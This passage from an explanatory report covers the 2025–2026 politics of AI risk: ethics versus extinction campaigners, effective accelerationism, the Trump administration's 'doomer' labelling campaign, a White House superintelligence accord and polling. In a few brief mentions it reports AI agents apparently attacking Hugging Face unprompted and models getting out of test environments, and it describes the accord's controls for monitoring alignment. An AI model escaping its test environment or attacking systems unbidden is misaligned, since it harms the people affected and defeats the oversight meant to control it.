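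Biden's 2023 executive order had a mixture of aims, which is evidence against the idea that governments can attend to only one kind of harm. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Both groups of campaigners lost when Trump revoked it. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act against intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, but it has passed no law on extinction risk. Colorado adopted a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and later postponed it after businesses objected.

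The critics' best examples come from Britain. At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said existing national and international processes could handle other harms better. The AI Security Institute's new remit is a stronger example, since the government dropped bias from it and kept catastrophic risks. But a government that wanted good relations with the Trump administration, which was hostile to work on bias, had reason to make that change regardless of its views on extinction.

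### Remedies in common

Some measures would help with both present harms and the risk of extinction. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can make other catastrophes more likely or harder to manage. If AI-generated falsehoods weakened trust in public health agencies, for example, a pandemic could kill more people. Someone who cares only about extinction would therefore have a reason to fight misinformation.

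Roytburg and Miller propose that the two fields share tools. Interpretability methods, which safety researchers developed to look for hidden aims in models, could help auditors find out why a model discriminates. Ethics researchers' experience of involving affected people in the design of systems could help safety researchers decide whose values an AI should follow. A shared test could require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly.

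The two sides can also agree on much larger measures. Torres, a sharp critic of Yudkowsky's worldview, supports a moratorium on AI research and would consider making it permanent. Torres and Yudkowsky could campaign for the same treaty, though for very different reasons.

Campaigners worried about extinction have a practical reason to care about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that talk of extinction mobilises people poorly, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI, so they have an interest in finding messages that work.

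The two groups disagree about other remedies. Many researchers who study present harms want companies to publish their models so that outsiders can examine them, but many safety researchers fear that a published model can't be recalled once someone finds a dangerous use for it. Laws on catastrophic risk also tend to apply only to the largest models. The reporting rule in Biden's order, for example, would not have covered an ordinary program that sorts patients or job applicants. Legislators who want to prevent both kinds of harm therefore need to find time to pass separate rules for small systems.

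## How "doomer" became a political label

Critics on the left fear that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harms AI does today. Accelerationists fear that the warnings will slow AI development, and they consider that delay harmful. People who hold this view have advised President Trump since January 2025, and in September 2026 his administration began using "effective altruist", along with "doomer", as a label for political enemies.

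### Why accelerationists count delay as a harm

Effective accelerationism began in 2022 with posts by a few pseudonymous Twitter users, the best known of whom called himself Beff Jezos. In 2023, Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name is a play on effective altruism. Its founders borrowed an idea from physics, that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that use up more of it. They saw life, markets and technology as later stages of the same process, and concluded that people should speed it up by building more intelligence. Even if the physics is right, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a process that uses up energy quickly, such as a forest fire, isn't necessarily good.

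Most supporters believed, without needing the physics, that technology makes people richer and healthier, and they resented calls to slow it down. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups, wrote the best-known statement of this view, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in October 2023. "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called deaths that a blocked AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He listed Beff Jezos among his "patron saints". His list of enemy ideas included both existential risk and tech ethics, although the people who work on those two subjects often criticise each other.

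The argument about delay is sound but incomplete, because the same kind of calculation can support caution. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million preventable deaths. But with 8 billion people alive, a year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would also save 6 million lives on average, without counting anyone not yet born. On these figures, the case for speed holds only if a year of extra care would reduce the risk by less than that.

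Andreessen doesn't do this calculation because he thinks there is no such risk. In an essay that June, he had called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, arguing that AI is a machine and doesn't want anything. That argument works well against the films but less well against Carlsmith, whose argument requires only a system that plans.

### Meme accounts and paid videos

Accelerationists also spent money to spread their view, and not only on election advertisements. Build American AI is a non-profit tied to Leading the Future, the super PAC network that Andreessen helps to fund. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, link the network to several anonymous accounts on X that mocked its opponents with lewd and offensive memes. One of them, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers in July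 2025. It posted generic jokes until October, around the time the non-profit began campaigning in public. Then it switched to AI and started arguing with "Jonathan Doomer", a self-described sceptic who had begun posting about AI on the same day. The timing suggests that the same people may have run both accounts, but doesn't prove it.

The non-profit also paid for videos, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Wired investigation. Lifestyle influencers first praised American innovation. Marketing agencies then offered creators $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China. In one suggested script, the speaker worried that China would get her children's personal data and take American jobs, then declared herself on Team USA. OpenAI told Wired that it had no corporate ties to the group and had not funded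 it, which is compatible with the company's president having given the network his own money.

Accelerationists accused the other side of similar tactics. The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot* repeats a claim from its March investigation that effective altruists in San Francisco conceived and funded Humans First, an "America First" group that protests against data centres, then recruited conservatives to front it. By The Dossier's account, the columnist Virginia Heffernan replied that the activists had fostered the group and handed it over, which she considered ordinary coalition-building. The Dossier is hostile to the movement, but it accepts that plenty of conservative scepticism about AI is genuine.

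### The September campaign

The White House joined in after Coxon's resignation. In the week Coxon's warning spread, David Sacks and his co-hosts on the technology podcast All-In suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the elections and the growing threat from open-source AI. Sacks was no longer AI czar but still advised the president. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", his name for a well-funded network that includes former Biden officials (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He was partly right, since one couple's fortune pays for much of the AI safety field and Anthropic has hired people from the Biden administration. But he left out his own side's donors and paid influencers, as well as the attack on Hugging Face, which had given people a reason for alarm without any coordination.

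Amodei called for a slower pace on Saturday 12 September. The next day Trump called demands for regulation "treasonous", according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. On Monday, as worry about AI helped push stock markets down, he wrote six posts on the subject, according to Outlook India's *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*. He called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots marching into American cities. About 20 minutes later, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump’s AI Message*, he added his two impeachments to a list of hoaxes that already included the Russia investigation and global warming, and blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats". He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an on-stage interview that day and told the audience over a speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

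Trump blamed Democrats, but Musk had just endorsed Amodei's call, and Steve Bannon had signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence. Trump also had a financial interest. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his 2026 disclosures show millions of dollars spent on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies. As with the AI companies' warnings, the financial interest is a reason to check his claim but doesn't make it false.

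Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Vice-President Vance was suspicious of such calls too, and The Dossier reports that he compared them to a "Trojan horse" that would protect the largest companies. The two explanations conflict, because a rule that bankrupts Anthropic can't also shield it from competitors.

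On Tuesday, House Speaker Mike Johnson offered a narrower reading of "hoax", telling reporters that Trump meant "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Many people in the AI safety community would agree that this is the more likely outcome, since the median estimates of the risk in their own surveys are well below 50%. But "hoax" implies that the people giving the warnings are lying, and Johnson's explanation included no evidence of that.

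The Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) also quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, who told Fox News that the push for AI safety "comes from a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruism of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission", according to *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The "Americanism" slogan contrasts loyalty to a country with a method for choosing charities, so it is hard to say what it means. It makes more sense as part of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, which the administration had banned from the department in February.

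On 17 September Semafor described these posts as a campaign. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Memes suit that purpose, but they leave out any reasons effective altruists have for their fears.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, made the longest case against them. In remarks that Townhall (2026) quotes with approval, he said a "doomsday cult" had been prophesying the end of humanity since the early 2000s, before modern AI existed, and had taken over the minds of researchers. He is right about the dates, but he left out Hinton. The cult theory can't explain Hinton's fear, which came only after a lifetime of building neural networks. Critics well outside Trump's circle also use the word "cult". Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why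 You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" the same week. Scholars who compare the movement to a religion usually mean something milder.

### The memo and the face of doomerism

The most detailed attack was a memo that circulated inside the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (2026). The memo's author, a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work for the White House, wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and future people over the living. The adviser also named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as builders of the network, and called their ties to it "The Anthropic knot".

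The family ties are real. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. The moral charges distort a real feature of the movement. Many effective altruists value a stranger abroad as much as a fellow citizen, and they send money abroad because it buys more there. Voters may dislike that, but it is different from valuing foreigners more. Some effective altruists do worry about the welfare of shrimp. The memo also brings up abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds", without tying any of them directly to Amodei. None of this bears on whether AI is dangerous.

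Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Trump and Amodei because "Dario's a little too weird" for the president. The allies made Amodei the face of doomerism, though he had urged readers in January to "avoid doomerism", has insisted that he isn't an effective altruist, and runs a company that builds the technology Yudkowsky wants to stop. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also called for a slower pace.

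### The case behind the slogans

Opponents of a slowdown also have serious arguments, and the strongest politically is about China. If advanced AI decides military and economic power, a country that slows down alone gives its rival the lead, and nobody can be sure that China would keep a promise to slow down too. Trump put this as "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

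This is a strong objection to slowing down unilaterally. It is weaker against an agreement with inspections, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose and Amodei hopes for eventually. It also assumes that the winner could control the AI it built, which is the point in dispute. China's intentions are unclear. Trump cited Xi Jinping's opposition to restricting AI, but China's state security minister had warned the same weekend that the technology threatened national security.

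Another objection, from The Dossier, is that the AI safety movement wants a "mutually credentialed set of approved individuals" and international bodies to act as gatekeepers for the technology. Voters couldn't remove them. The worry has some basis because the circle of evaluators is small. But without new rules, a handful of chief executives make the same decisions, and voters can't remove them either.

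Townhall argues that existing law already covers the harms that have actually happened. Fraud and hacking are still illegal when someone uses AI, and civil-rights and consumer-protection laws still apply. It wants lawmakers to enforce those laws and avoid building a permanent regulatory system around speculation. This approach works fairly well for deepfakes and scams, but less well for the attack on Hugging Face, because criminal law usually depends on intent and the agents seem to have acted without being told to. Punishment after the fact is also little use against a disaster on the scale that the warnings describe.

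### How effective altruists answered

The effective altruism movement mostly responded by trying to explain itself. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report of 9 November, follows the movement's supporters after a mid-October conference in New York. By then the New York Post had called them a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had named them "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and saw the attention as a chance to open up. Attendance had recovered after the difficult years that followed the collapse of FTX, and people were now curious about the movement.

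Robinson's main factual point was that effective altruism covers more than AI. He said AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but global health and development has received much more money for many years. If so, "shrimp over families" is a bad summary of a movement that spends heavily on keeping poor families alive. Robinson has an interest in saying this, but his account is consistent with the movement's origins in comparing charities.

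Effective altruism has no leader or official spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs the charity platform Giving What We Can, thinks this is good, even if it means "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The people with the largest audiences were also distancing themselves from the movement. In 2025, Daniela Amodei said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology." The members are also easy to caricature. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% were left-leaning, about 69% were men and 75% were white.

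The campaign didn't persuade the movement to talk less about AI. 80,000 Hours (2026) published a plan for the new Congress ten days after the midterms, and on 30 November it urged readers to spend 2027 working on AI safety.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Five days after Curi and Caputo's report on the memo, Amodei and Trump signed the same document. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September also carries the signatures of Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman, Musk and Huang. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that companies training frontier models should have:

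1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

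The accord came two weeks after the "hoax" remark, but it is a smaller reversal than it seems. Trump had denied that AI would take over the world and had rejected regulation, and the accord does not require him to change either position. He called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, and he said companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single way of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, as it could have under Anthropic's draft bill.

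The administration had several reasons to sign something. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments, and the clause on hacking seems to respond to them. Markets had fallen, and the midterms were five weeks away. The AI safety community can take some credit for the word "alignment" in the document the president signed, since the term was originally its own. But the word had long been common in the industry, so its presence doesn't show that the community's arguments persuaded anyone in the White House.

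On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), from The White Rabbit Report, a newsletter that quotes the official documents, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI until the government adopts another. In federal documents, Bostrom's word for a hypothetical system can now refer to existing software such as spam filters, which makes it harder to discuss a ban on superintelligence in official language. RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes a White House spokesperson who said the name should reflect the technology's "full promise".

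On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) linked the announcement to his meeting with the companies' leaders. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Force, and one of his deputies is Emil Michael, who three weeks earlier had called the ideas behind AI safety dystopian. At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and "model control and accountability", according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The last of these is close to what people in AI safety have worried about for 20 years. But the Force must also report on overregulation, according to the White Rabbit Report.

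On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes it as a unit to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The memo that set it up, dated 13 October, also directs it to advise on laws that promote the technology "without burdensome regulation". The task force absorbs an earlier unit set up to challenge state AI laws. The administration was therefore studying the risks of AI while preparing to fight states that had passed laws on them.

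The midterms weakened the administration's position in Congress but not its enthusiasm for AI. Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* counted at least 252 House seats and 54 Senate seats for the Democrats, with some races still undecided. Days later, Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" and said only foolish leaders would turn down the riches it brings. Huang testified before Congress around the start of December and, according to a second-hand account in Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, mostly said that he didn't know or didn't recall. The task force has 120 days to report, so its report is due in February 2027, about a month after Democrats take control of both chambers, unless it extends the deadline.

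### Whether the label changed anyone's mind

Forlini suggests that the campaign backfired, because hostility to AI seems to have grown since it began. Her evidence is a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But Politico published it on 16 September, two days after the "Hoax Buster" posts, too soon to measure their effect, and a single poll can't show that hostility has grown.

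*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that poll respondents were split over whether to slow AI development and risk falling behind, and that Trump's voters in particular prioritized keeping the lead over China. Someone can believe that AI might destroy humanity and still oppose a slowdown. If many Republicans hold both views, the argument about China has more support among them than the claim that the danger is invented.

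In a later poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 8 October 2026).

The gap of roughly 25 points could have arisen because the label sorted people by party, or because Democrats distrust a technology that Trump promotes. It could also have existed before September. Distinguishing these explanations would require answers to the same question from an earlier poll, or an experiment that randomly attributes the same warning to "researchers", "effective altruists" or "doomers".

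The poll does suggest that the campaign failed to persuade most of its audience. Weeks after Trump called the fear a hoax, about half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast. Most Republicans and most Democrats wanted the government to make sure that AI stays under human control, and 67% of all adults disapproved of Trump's handling of the issue. Few people thought either party would handle AI better than the other, which suggests that the subject had not yet become as partisan as climate change.

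The label probably affected politicians and companies more than voters. It gave Republican officials a reason to dismiss warnings without examining them and Anthropic another reason to keep its distance from effective altruism. Even so, some Republicans who had reason to follow the president on AI regulation, including Byron Donalds in Florida, did not.
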